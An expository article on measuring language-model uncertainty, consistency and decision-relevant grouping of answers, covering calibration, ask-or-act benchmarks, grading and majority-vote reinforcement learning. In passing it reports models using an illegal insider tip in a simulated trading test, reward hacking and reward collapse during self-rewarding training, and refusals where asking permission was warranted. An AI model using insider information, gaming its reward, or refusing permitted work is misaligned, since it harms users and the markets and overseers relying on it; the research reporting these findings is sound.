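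They also prove that the Bayes risk is never higher than the average loss between the samples and the true answer. If the true answer is the Pacific and the Atlantic, as in their example, the average loss of the three samples is 1.67, and the Bayes risk is 1. A high Bayes risk therefore means that the samples are far from the true answer on average. The samples can also be far from it when the Bayes risk is low, because they may all contain the same mistake.

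In tests with four models and 20 samples per question, Tomov and colleagues found that the Bayes risk predicted response quality better than semantic entropy and other measures on four of five kinds of structure. On the fifth, questions with a single short answer, it was only competitive; most existing measures were designed for such questions. The researchers judged quality by the same losses that defined the Bayes risk, or by related ones. This is appropriate if those losses reflect what users need, but it gives the Bayes risk an advantage.

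### Calibration of expected utility

The model's own distribution is a reasonable source of beliefs only if it is fairly accurate. Wang and Holmes test this by comparing expected with actual utility. Suppose the loss is zero-one and the largest meaning group contains seven of the ten answers. The expected loss is 0.3, so if the model is well calibrated, the answer from that group should be wrong on 30% of such questions. If it is wrong on 45% of them, the calibration error for those questions is 0.15. In general, let f(s) be the average actual loss on questions where the Bayes risk is s. The calibration error is the average of |f(s) − s| over all questions, and researchers estimate it by binning questions with similar values of s.

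This test ignores differences that don't affect utility. For example, a model that always writes longer answers than the references can pass if the extra length makes no difference to the user, even though it would fail a test that compared the probabilities of whole texts.

Calibration is a stricter requirement than a high AUROC, a score common in this field, because AUROC depends only on how a measure ranks questions. Halving every estimate of risk would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a system that runs a check only when the expected loss exceeds the check's price would then check too rarely.

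For question answering, Wang and Holmes sampled 1,000 questions from each of five datasets and drew ten responses to each question. The utility was GPT-4o-mini's rating of how consistent each response was with the reference answer. They compared their measure with two methods that ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. Their measure generally had the lowest calibration error, except on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The comparison favours their measure somewhat, because only it had access to the utility score. All the methods could be overconfident when they indicated low uncertainty.

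Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, raised the calibration error of token probabilities by 0.1 to 0.2. Wang and Holmes also measured the calibration of expected utility in Llama 3.1 70B before and after tuning, and found much less deterioration on every dataset except TruthfulQA. Some of the deterioration in the earlier results may therefore have concerned wording that doesn't matter to users.

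A second experiment shows the difference between the Bayes risk and the part of it that more information can remove. The models translated 500 English sentences into Tamil and 500 into Kurdish, with four example translations in the prompt. The task was to choose which sentences to send to a more expensive prompt with 128 examples. For each sentence, Wang and Holmes calculated the current Bayes risk minus the expected Bayes risk after four more examples. The model produced these examples itself by translating reworded versions of the sentence.

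Sending the sentences with the largest expected reduction first gave better translations than choosing at random for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Sending those with the highest total Bayes risk was not always better than random. A sentence with many equally good translations has a high Bayes risk under a score that compares wording, and no number of examples will remove it.

The advantage of the expected reduction was smaller for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Wang and Holmes suggest that this may be due to the model's poorer calibration, since its average calibration error on the two languages was 0.303, compared with about 0.1 or less for the GPT models. They also warn that their measure is not guaranteed to outperform heuristic alternatives, especially when the model is severely miscalibrated. The formula treats the model's distribution over possible correct answers as accurate, so any errors in that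 distribution carry over into the estimated loss, and a cruder measure that relies less on the probabilities can then do better.

### When to ask before acting

A system that can ask its user a question should do so if it expects the answer to reduce the loss by more than asking adds to it. If getting a fully reliable answer added 3 to the gardener's loss, asking would be worthwhile on Tuesday, when the answer would reduce the expected loss by 4.5, but not on Monday, when it would reduce it by only 2. A system that asked whenever decision entropy exceeded 0.7 bits would ask on Monday but not on Tuesday.

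People seem to follow something like the expected-loss rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" Participants could list everything, list only one category (soft drinks or cocktails, for example), or ask what the customer wanted. Each category had either two or four options, and the customer was either equally likely to want each category or almost certain to want a particular one.

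With the longer list, participants asked more often when the customer's preference was uncertain. With the shorter list, uncertainty had no clear effect on asking, and participants listed everything more often instead. Tsvilodub and her co-authors explain this with expected regret. In their model, a list of the right category has a utility of 1, a list of the wrong category has a utility of 0, and the full list has a utility of 1 minus the effort of giving it. Putting their fitted average values into the model gives the following expected regrets for the best direct answer:

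| Customer's preference | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Either category equally likely | 0.11 | 0.32 |

When the full list is short, giving it takes little effort and works for every customer, so knowing what the customer wants adds little. In the model, the probability of asking rises with regret, and the model fitted the answers better than versions that ignored either effort or uncertainty. It didn't capture some patterns, such as participants' tendency to choose the category mentioned last in the scenario when both were equally likely.

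In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to act, ask or do something else after a request such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Uncertainty was varied by having one, two or three cabinets. In other scenarios a mistake was much more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings for asking rose by about 20 points when there were two options instead of one, but didn't rise further with three. Ratings for acting directly fell by about 26 points with two options and by another 8 with three. Part of this fall may have occurred simply because participants rated each cabinet separately and had to divide their choice among more of them.

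Higher stakes had a smaller effect, raising the rating for asking by 4.5 points and lowering the rating for acting by 6.6. Both changes are in the direction expected regret predicts, but they are small given how much worse it is to take a sledgehammer to the wrong door than to open the wrong cabinet. Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted their model only to the first experiment, partly because there is no obvious common scale for the time wasted by a long answer and the possibly irreversible damage to a door. They also did not vary how burdensome asking was, so the experiments don't show whether people weigh that burden correctly.

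*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler rule for language models, one that needs no probabilities. A model should act if one action is acceptable in every case that the available information allows. This is essentially van Rooy's condition for an answer that resolves a decision problem. For example, if a group choosing an apartment hasn't settled one of its preferences but the same apartment is best either way, the model doesn't need to ask. If each case has an acceptable action but no action suits them all, the model should ask. If the request is impossible, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints.

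The rule identifies questions that can't affect the action, but it doesn't measure what the other questions are worth. No single action is best for the gardener both with and without frost, so the rule would require asking on Monday as well as Tuesday, even at a cost of 3.

Li and colleagues built 4,320 tasks in pairs. The right choice was to act in one task of each pair and to ask or change a constraint in the other. GPT-6-Astra chose correctly in 92.6% of the tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted. Its error rate was 14% on those tasks and under 1% on the rest. Similarly, 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551 errors were on tasks where it should have acted. Both models were good at detecting missing information but worse at identifying when it made no difference to the decision.

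The instructions for the response also affected the choice. On a subset of 2,160 tasks, Li and colleagues compared the original prompts with prompts that specified exactly what each response should contain. A third version also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting, asking and changing a constraint:

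| Prompt | GPT-6-Astra | Claude-5-Sonnet | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| Explicit content | 94.6% | 90.6% | 95.8% |
| Explicit content and evidence | 97.6% | 94.2% | 97.0% |

The share of fully correct responses, including the action or question itself, rose much more, from 51% to 94% for GPT-6-Astra with explicit instructions. Much of that increase arose because the original test's prompts didn't consistently specify the format the checker required. The improvement in the choices themselves is harder to attribute to formatting, since all of GPT-6-Astra's responses were readable under every prompt. Listing the best action for each possibility makes a model work out whether the actions differ, which it needs to know to decide whether to ask. Once the instructions were explicit, also reminding models that they could ask or change a constraint made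 little difference.

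## Consistency tests and answer grading

A model's *consistency score* is the probability that two of its answers, either to the same prompt or to two wordings of it, fall in the same group. If p(g | x) is the probability that an answer to prompt x falls in group g, the score for prompts x and x′ is

C(x, x′) = Σ p(g | x) p(g | x′), summed over the groups g.

With ten sampled answers to one prompt, the simplest estimate is the share of the 45 pairs that match. For the ten frost forecasts, 5 pairs (0.11) have the same meaning and 21 pairs (0.47) lead the gardener to the same action. The earlier figures of 0.20 and 0.52 were higher because treating the sample shares as exact probabilities also counts each answer as a match with itself.

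A model can be consistent in meaning but not in decision, or the reverse. Suppose it answers "1 °C" all ten times it is asked "How cold will it get tonight?" and "perhaps 1 °C" all ten times it is asked "What's tonight's low?". If the meaning groups ignore hedges, these answers have the same meaning, but they lead to different decisions by the cautious gardener, who covers the plants after "perhaps 1 °C" but not after "1 °C".

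| Answer to first wording | Answer to second wording | Consistency in meaning | Consistency in decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 °C | −2 °C | 0 | 1 |
| 1 °C | perhaps 1 °C | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who measured only meaning would report a problem in the first case, where the wording makes no difference to the plants, and miss the problem in the second, where the wording determines whether the gardener covers them.

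Since merging groups never lowers the chance of agreement, two studies' scores are comparable only if they group answers in the same way.

A low score between two wordings doesn't prove that the wording made the difference. If both wordings produce −1 °C half the time and 1 °C half the time, the score between them is 0.5, but so is the score within each. The effect of the rewording is the average of the two scores within the wordings minus the score between them, which simplifies to

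½ Σ (p(g | x) − p(g | x′))².

This is zero when both wordings produce the same mix of groups. Faghih and colleagues avoided the problem by switching off random sampling.

Superficial changes to a prompt can have a large effect on a model's decisions. In one simulated test, a model trades shares for a struggling company and receives an illegal insider tip. Llama 3.3 70B used the tip in 43% of runs when the company had one invented name and in 88% when it had another. The consistency score averages 0.65 within each prompt and is 0.45 between the two, so changing the name lowers it by about 0.2. With changes to names, wording or formatting, three models went from never using the tip to using it in at least 70% of runs, although the GPT and Claude models in the test always refused.

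Prompts that differ only in the company name don't have exactly the same meaning, but they count as equivalent because the name gives no reason to decide differently. A rewording test therefore needs an equivalence rule for prompts as well as for answers, and that rule can also be based on either meaning or decisions.

### Acting, asking and refusing

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured how consistently models decide whether they have permission to act. Each of 156 short scenarios contains a user's instruction, some context and a proposed action, such as moving a file to the trash. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Ten models judged every scenario five times.

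Sixteen of the scenarios were paraphrases of others. The models made the same decision on the paraphrase as on the original in 81% to 100% of comparisons, with an average of 89%. When an identical scenario was repeated, they also agreed 89% of the time on average, which suggests that paraphrasing added little to the random variation. This comparison is rough because the average for repeats covers all the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 may be an exception, with 87.5% agreement on paraphrases and 96% on repeats. However, in 11 of the 160 combinations of model and paraphrase, the rate of acting changed by at least 60 percentage points.

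The format of the question often mattered more. Pochampally presented 48 of the scenarios in five ways, for example by reordering the four options or letting the model reply in its own words. The largest change in a model's rate of acting ranged from 4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. Models that more often gave the same decision on all five repeats also tended to change less between formats.

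Pochampally also measured agreement between the models, using each model's most frequent decision on each scenario. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.635 (95% interval 0.570–0.694) with all four responses and 0.685 (0.616–0.749) when they were reduced to "act" or "not act". Unlike the consistency score, alpha can fall when responses are merged, because merging also makes chance agreement more likely. The increase therefore suggests that part of the models' disagreement was about how to hold back rather than whether to. The intervals overlap considerably, but the two values could still differ reliably because they come from the same scenarios, so an interval for the difference would be more informative.

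Some of the disagreement was only about labels. Two other models read the reasons that three of the tested models gave for their decisions, without seeing the decisions. Both concluded that 41 of 146 refusals were based on missing permission, which should have led the model to ask instead of refusing.

Merging the three ways of not acting suits someone who only wants to know whether the agent will delete a file immediately, but not the user who has to reply. In a version of the test with simulated tools, Pochampally answered the agents' questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent then acted after 97.5% of simple permission questions but only 33% of questions about timing, which a plain yes doesn't answer.

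### When answers should change

A model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent, so a consistency test also needs cases where the answer should change. DelegationBench has 48 matched pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in one relevant feature, such as whether the user can undo a deletion. Pochampally wrote a simple rule after seeing the benchmark to show that agreement with people isn't enough. Under this rule, the answer is to request information if the scenario contains certain phrases, to ask permission if it contains certain risk words outside the instruction, and to act otherwise.

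The rule agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models' rates of acting moved in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement with the annotators, but raising the stakes didn't change its rate of acting in any of the 12 pairs designed to test this. These results depend on how well the pairs isolate one feature, and 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed.

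*Calibration Is Not Enough* applies similar requirements to confidence scores. A score should be *stable* across answers with the same meaning, *sensitive* to differences in meaning, and *robust* to superficial changes in the prompt when the answer keeps its meaning. Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores within the largest meaning group. Sensitivity compares the typical gap between scores in the largest and smallest groups with the typical gap within the largest.

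A simulation of 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, each with ten answers, shows why the usual tests can miss a lack of sensitivity. A method that scored answers only by the question's difficulty had a calibration error of only 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Its stability was a perfect 1, but its sensitivity was 0 because it gave right and wrong answers to a question the same score. In experiments with 11 language models, most of the ten real methods were robust and stable but were poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

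Applying these tests to decision groups would require measuring confidence in the action rather than in the answer, because only confidence in the action should be stable within a group. If the shares of the ten frost forecasts are the probabilities, −4 °C has a 20% chance of being correct and −2 °C has a 30% chance, so a good confidence score should differ between the two answers. But the chance that the plants need covering is 60% whichever of the two the gardener reads.

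### Free-text advice in a military crisis

It is harder to tell whether two answers recommend the same thing when they are paragraphs of advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models of the time to advise the US president in a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. They sampled 20 responses in each simulation and compared every pair.

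The first method tried grouped two responses together if each entailed the other. Inconsistency was the share of pairs in different groups, or 1 minus the consistency score. It was so high for every model that it couldn't distinguish between them, because nearly every response contained a different set of details. Requiring entailment in only one direction and no contradiction didn't help, since most pairs neither entailed nor contradicted each other.

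They therefore used BERTScore, which matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, taking context into account. They subtracted the similarity from 1, so identical texts have an inconsistency of 0 and unrelated texts have one of about 1. To check the measure, they had a model edit answers to general questions. The average inconsistency was 0.08 when the model replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when it reordered clauses or sentences, and 0.37 when it changed the meaning but kept the structure. They took 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

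All five models had average scores above that threshold. But this check concerned meaning, and nobody labelled the military responses by the action they recommended. The published examples allow a rough comparison:

| Inconsistency | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Express regret, propose talks and keep forces in place | Much the same |
| 0.47 | Open talks and reinforce the task force with ships and aircraft | Open talks and reinforce it with electronic-warfare and unmanned systems |
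| 0.65 | Pull the task force back | Keep a defensive posture and send help to the damaged destroyer |
| 0.72 | Send more ships to the region | Move the task force away |
| 0.73 | Start UN talks, withdraw the destroyer and send no more troops for now | Call a UN meeting, fund automated defences and allow non-lethal force |

The score generally rises as the recommendations diverge, but it doesn't closely track the recommended action. The responses in the 0.72 pair give opposite instructions for moving the ships, while those in the 0.73 pair both begin with diplomacy. The two similar plans at 0.47 also score higher than the average for texts edited to have an entirely different meaning. Two long responses that differed only in whether the fleet should advance or withdraw could get a low score despite recommending opposite actions.

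In another experiment, the models ranked 19 fixed actions, from a diplomatic visit to a full nuclear attack. GPT-4 had been the most inconsistent model in free text, but its rankings were among the most consistent. Its free-text responses may therefore have varied more in detail than in the actions they favored. The ranking task is not a direct check, though, because rankings can agree on much of the order by putting the nuclear options last.

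Shrivastava and colleagues also switched off random sampling and varied the prompt. For most models, rewordings that kept the meaning caused about as much inconsistency as sampling at a low temperature of 0.2. Prompts that changed the countries, the crisis or the model's role caused more inconsistency. The researchers assumed that these prompts still called for the same decision, but acknowledged that what a model knows about each conflict might affect its advice.

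A more direct test would record what each response implies for the president's choices, such as whether the ships advance, stay or withdraw and whether their crews may use force. Researchers could then calculate a separate consistency score for each choice. Responses that differed only in how they described the diplomacy would no longer count as different decisions about the ships.

### Grading against a reference

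Grading compares a model's answer with a reference answer, and this comparison doesn't have to be symmetric. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether a candidate answer, if it replaced the reference, would "convey at least the same information to someone asking this question". The candidate also could not add misleading or superfluous information.

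The raters accepted 55% of the candidates that didn't match a reference exactly. Their judgements were fairly reliable, since two randomly chosen raters of the same example agreed 92% of the time. A common automatic score, which measures how many words two answers share, handles such cases badly. It gives "0.5–1.4 m" a score of 0 against the reference "50–140 cm", but gives "rain" 0.67 against "infrequent rain".

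The answer equivalence relation that Bulian and colleagues define isn't a true equivalence relation, because it isn't symmetric. One reference answer to the question of why Warsaw has so many plant species is "location". A candidate that explains what is special about the location improves on this and should pass, but if the fuller answer were the reference, "location" would leave out important information and should fail. The relation may not be transitive either, since several small additions could each be acceptable but together make an answer too long.

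Grading only has to compare each answer with the reference, so this asymmetry isn't a problem there. But if researchers use the same judgements to group sampled answers, the result would depend on which answer they treated as the reference. Requiring each answer to be an acceptable replacement for the other would make the judgements symmetric, though not necessarily transitive.

The raters' question mentions the person asking but not what that person will do with the answer. If the reference is "−4 °C", the candidate "below zero" gives less information and would probably fail. Either answer is enough for a gardener who only has to decide whether to cover the plants, but a gardener whose fleece protects plants down to −3 °C needs the exact figure.

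*When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang et al., 2026) grades medical answers by the main action they recommend. Its benchmark contains 639 questions based on published reports of unusual cases. Most ask for the next step in a patient's care. The grader, GPT-5.2, accepts a response if its primary procedure matches the one in the reference, and rejects recommendations that are too vague or that mention the right procedure without making it the main one. Physicians agreed with 93% of 100 sampled verdicts. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested, and it answered 56% of the questions correctly on its own and up to 82% when it could consult retrieved case reports.

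Comparing only the main action can hide dangerous differences in how to carry it out. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis usually take low doses of methotrexate once a week, and some have died after taking the drug daily by mistake. A grader that ignored dose and frequency unless they changed the type of treatment would accept both "methotrexate weekly" and "methotrexate daily". The resulting accuracy would measure how well the model chooses treatments, but not whether a patient could safely follow its instructions.

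In some published examples, the grader is also stricter than a doctor's next decision seems to require. In one case, the reference answer is to arrange emergency angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. The model recommended urgent angiography with embolisation, a procedure that blocks the bleeding vessel. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because it goes beyond the immediate next step, but a doctor following either answer would presumably call the same radiology team. In another case, the model named the right drug, which was the main treatment, but its response was marked as a failure because it left out readmission to hospital and a follow-up scan.

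Whether these verdicts are right depends on the decision being tested. The omitted scan matters to someone planning the patient's care, but not to someone choosing between drugs. Grading the treatment, the dose and the follow-up separately would let readers apply the results to either decision. This method would still treat every mismatch as equally bad, unlike a score based on expected loss.

### Stable decisions and the reasons behind them

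Consistent decisions can rest on bad reasons. Suppose a model answers "−2 °C" every night in January because it repeats the monthly average. A gardener who relies on it covers the plants every night, which is usually right but unnecessary on an unusually mild night. Neither grouping answers by decision nor grouping them by meaning would reveal the problem, because the answers are identical. Comparing the model's explanations would detect reasons that change from one sample to the next, but not a wrong reason that stays the same.

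One way to test the reasons for a model's decision is to use matched pairs, changing a relevant fact and checking whether the decision changes too. Another is to ask for the model's beliefs separately and check whether they fit its actions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient.

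Their first test checks whether the stated probability contains all the relevant information that the model uses to decide. If it does, knowing the action as well should not improve a prediction of the outcome based on that probability. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of frost on each of 100 nights and recommends covering the plants on 50 of them. Frost comes on 25 of those 50 nights and on 5 of the others. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, since frost comes on 30 of the 100 nights. But the recommendations separate the colder nights from the milder ones, so the model used information that its stated probability left out.

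A model that chose its probabilities and actions at random would pass this test, so a second test checks whether actions change systematically with beliefs. As the stated chance of frost rises, the model should become no less likely to recommend covering the plants. Neither test requires the researcher to know the model's utilities. In four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that the models' actions revealed information missing from their stated beliefs, but that the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. A model that passes both tests behaves as if its stated beliefs guided its actions, but the tests don't show that the beliefs caused the actions.

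Other experiments have found larger gaps. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs about its situation from its internal activations, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best move under those beliefs minus the expected value of the move the model made.

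The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the estimated beliefs became less certain after reasoning, so the improvement didn't come from greater certainty about the grid. In three examples where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered a separate question about whether the way was blocked.

Some of the apparent gap may come from errors in how the researchers inferred the model's values. Their value estimates predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, in a task with four possible moves. The three wall examples don't depend on those estimates, but Okcu and colleagues present the examples only as illustrations.

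DelegationBench compares models' judgments about what they should do with what they do. On the same 48 scenarios, every model asked the user for permission less often when it had to carry out the task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 47.5% of the time when judging and 4.2% of the time when carrying out the task. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action and whether the instructions mentioned permission, so the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

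A consistency score based on a model's stated judgements can therefore be a poor guide to how consistently it acts. Still, each model was more likely to use the proposed tool in scenarios where it had more often judged acting acceptable. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules about permission, they followed the rules in at least 97% of cases. The larger gaps appeared in scenarios without such rules, where the models had to infer what the user would allow.

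## Reinforcement learning rewards that depend on groups of answers

Consistency scores measure how often a model's answers agree. Some training methods use that agreement as a reward, so the model learns to give consistent answers more often. Others reward an answer for differing from the other sampled answers. Both need a rule for which answers count as the same, and changing that rule can reverse which answers training makes more likely.

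### Group-relative training

Reinforcement learning gives each answer a numerical reward and updates the model's parameters to favour high-reward answers. A reward of 0.6 may be good for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one, so older methods trained a second model to predict each prompt's expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no second model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average.

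For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean of the rewards and σ is their standard deviation. The update makes every token of an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Larger advantages have a larger effect, within limits that stop a single update from changing the model too much. If all the rewards are equal, σ is zero and the formula is undefined. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, follow the usual convention and set every advantage to zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

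Many rewards are either 1 or 0. If a share p of the group gets 1, the formula gives those answers an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and the others −√(p/(1 − p)). In a group of eight, a single success therefore has an advantage of 2.65, while if seven answers succeed, each has an advantage of 0.38.

When a program can check answers against a known solution, the reward for an answer doesn't depend on the other answers. Without known solutions, some methods use the group of answers to decide what to reward.

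### Rewarding agreement

The simplest such reward is a majority vote. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracts the final answer from each response, finds the most frequent one, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches it and 0 to the rest. The name is short for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without seeing the solutions. This training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. The model's average accuracy over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its accuracy fell slightly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

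The reward in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, the share of the sample in an answer's meaning group, is a graded version of this vote. Its average is the agreement probability Σ p(c)², and training that raises this average tends to lower semantic entropy. The same paper compares the method with ordinary GRPO, which needs the correct answers:

| Model and test | Before training | Rewarding agreement | Rewarding correct answers |
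|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five mathematics tests | 30.7% | 48.1% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 15.9% | 28.8% | 33.8% |

The gains seem to come mainly from choosing better among solutions the model could already produce. When the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right, the trained model did better for small *k*, but the untrained model matched or outperformed it for large *k*.

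The grouping procedure had a large effect on whether this training worked. For mathematics, fixed rules for comparing final answers were enough. For open questions, the researchers first tried DeBERTa, a small language model with about 300 million parameters. They report that its poor grouping led to frequent reward hacking, meaning that the reward rose without the answers really improving. Training succeeded after they switched to a larger model built to compare answers, though they give no figures for the failed attempts.

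Both methods compare only final answers. As in Till and colleagues' work on multiple-choice questions, this is decision equivalence for someone whose only decision is which answer to write down. Neither method accounts for how the answer would be used afterwards.

### Eight forecasts and three sets of advantages

Suppose a model in training answers the question about tonight's temperature eight times. Three answers are 2 °C, two are −1 °C, two are −2 °C and one is −4 °C. A majority vote by meaning selects 2 °C. For the gardener who believes each forecast, the vote is five to three in favour of covering the plants. The road service grits at 2 °C or below, so all eight answers lead it to the same action. The advantages under the three groupings are:

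| Answer | Samples | By meaning | By the gardener's decision | By the road service's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 3 | +1.29 | −1.29 | 0 |
| −1 °C | 2 | −0.77 | +0.77 | 0 |
| −2 °C | 2 | −0.77 | +0.77 | 0 |
| −4 °C | 1 | −0.77 | +0.77 | 0 |

Grouping answers by meaning makes 2 °C more likely, but grouping them by the gardener's decision makes it less likely, because the votes for frost are split among three temperatures. Grouping by the road service's decision produces no update.

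The graded reward changes the reward values, but grouping by meaning still conflicts with grouping by the gardener's decision. By meaning, the rewards are 3/8 for 2 °C, 2/8 for −1 °C and −2 °C, and 1/8 for −4 °C, which give advantages of +1.13, −0.38 and −1.89. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding such distinctions among the losing answers. By the gardener's decision, the graded reward gives the same advantages as a majority vote. When there are only two reward values, the advantages depend only on which answers get the larger one, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size.

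The result also depends on which answers happen to be sampled. If one of the three 2 °C answers had been −1 °C instead, −1 °C would have won the vote by meaning, and the remaining 2 °C answers would have had a negative advantage. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by placing the same response in 100 different groups of 16. Under several self-generated rewards, including majority voting, a correct response could have a positive advantage in one group and a negative one in another. They propose averaging an answer's advantage over many possible groups. The gardener's vote is more stable in this example, because the same change would only have widened the majority to six against two. A nearly even split between two actions would be just as sensitive, however.

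### When the majority is wrong

A majority vote can give mostly accurate rewards even when the winning answer is wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Early in their training on AIME 2024, the winning answer was correct on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those the correct solution would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most also differed from the wrong winner and still got a reward of 0.

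If the winner is wrong and has a share w of the sample, and correct answers have a share c, the share of accurate rewards is 1 − w − c. With many different answers, w and c can both be small. But if there are only two groups, one of them right, w and c add up to 1 and every reward is wrong. The accuracy of the gardener's rewards therefore depends entirely on whether the majority is right:

| True temperature | Accurate rewards, by meaning | Accurate rewards, by the gardener's decision |
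|---|---|---|
| −2 °C | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 1 °C | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 2 °C | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Here, a reward based on meaning is accurate if it correctly indicates whether the temperature is right, and a reward based on decisions is accurate if it correctly indicates whether the action is right. A vote between two actions is often more likely to be right than a vote among many temperatures, so grouping by decision could still give better rewards overall, even though it loses the protection that scattered errors provide.

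Taking more samples helps only if the model's most probable answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case of two possible answers, such as the gardener's choice. Suppose the model forecasts frost 60% of the time. The chance of a majority against frost is about 27% with nine samples and about 5% with 65, and it shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. If there is no frost, however, a larger sample only makes a wrong majority more likely, and the mistake can't be detected from the model's answers alone.

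### Early gains and later collapse

When training rewards the most popular answer, a wrong answer that wins the vote can become even more popular in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem and proposes using an external tool to verify answers before the vote.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse where this process ends. Their training objective adds up the reward and a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. If the reward stayed fixed and training reached the best value of this objective, the winning group's probability would rise from p to

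p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the probability of the gardener's frost group would rise from 0.63 to 0.82, then to 0.92 after a second round. Real updates move the probability only part of the way to these values. He et al. prove that if the same answer keeps winning and each update makes it more probable, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is right.

In that limit, texts within the winning group keep their original relative proportions. For the eight forecasts, grouping by meaning would lead to a model that always answers 2 °C. Applying the same mathematics to the gardener's groups would lead to a model that answers −1 °C 40% of the time, −2 °C 40% and −4 °C 20%. Decision entropy would be zero, but semantic entropy would still be 1.52 bits. The training would not have helped the model choose among the three temperatures, at most one of which is right. That disagreement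 would matter again if the gardener bought the fleece that works down to −3 °C.

The experiments by He and colleagues followed the predicted pattern. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority vote and once with rewards based on the correct answers. At first, the majority-vote run matched or slightly outperformed the correct-answer run. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on test problems fell. Changing the sampling temperature, batch size, penalties and number of samples mostly affected when this collapse happened. Even with the most stable combination, it happened after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data.

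They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using its confidence as the reward. The correctness of its most probable answer changed on only three. On the other 22, training strengthened whatever answer the model already preferred. Training on a problem where the model preferred a wrong answer could still correct its answers to other problems.

### Why wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for that result. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and each update combines many prompts. In batches of 64 to 128, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. One wrong vote therefore has little effect, unless mistakes on many prompts push the parameters in the same direction.

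They tested this by calculating, for the same responses, the update from majority-vote rewards and the update from correct rewards. The cosine of the angle between the two is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. After correcting for sampling noise, Wilson and colleagues estimated it at 1.00 to 1.01 for all five models they tested. (Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

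They then deliberately corrupted the correct rewards. In one version they reversed rewards at random. In the other they reversed a similar number by a rule based on length, targeting the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones:

| Wrong rewards | Cosine, random errors | Cosine, errors that follow the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
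| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

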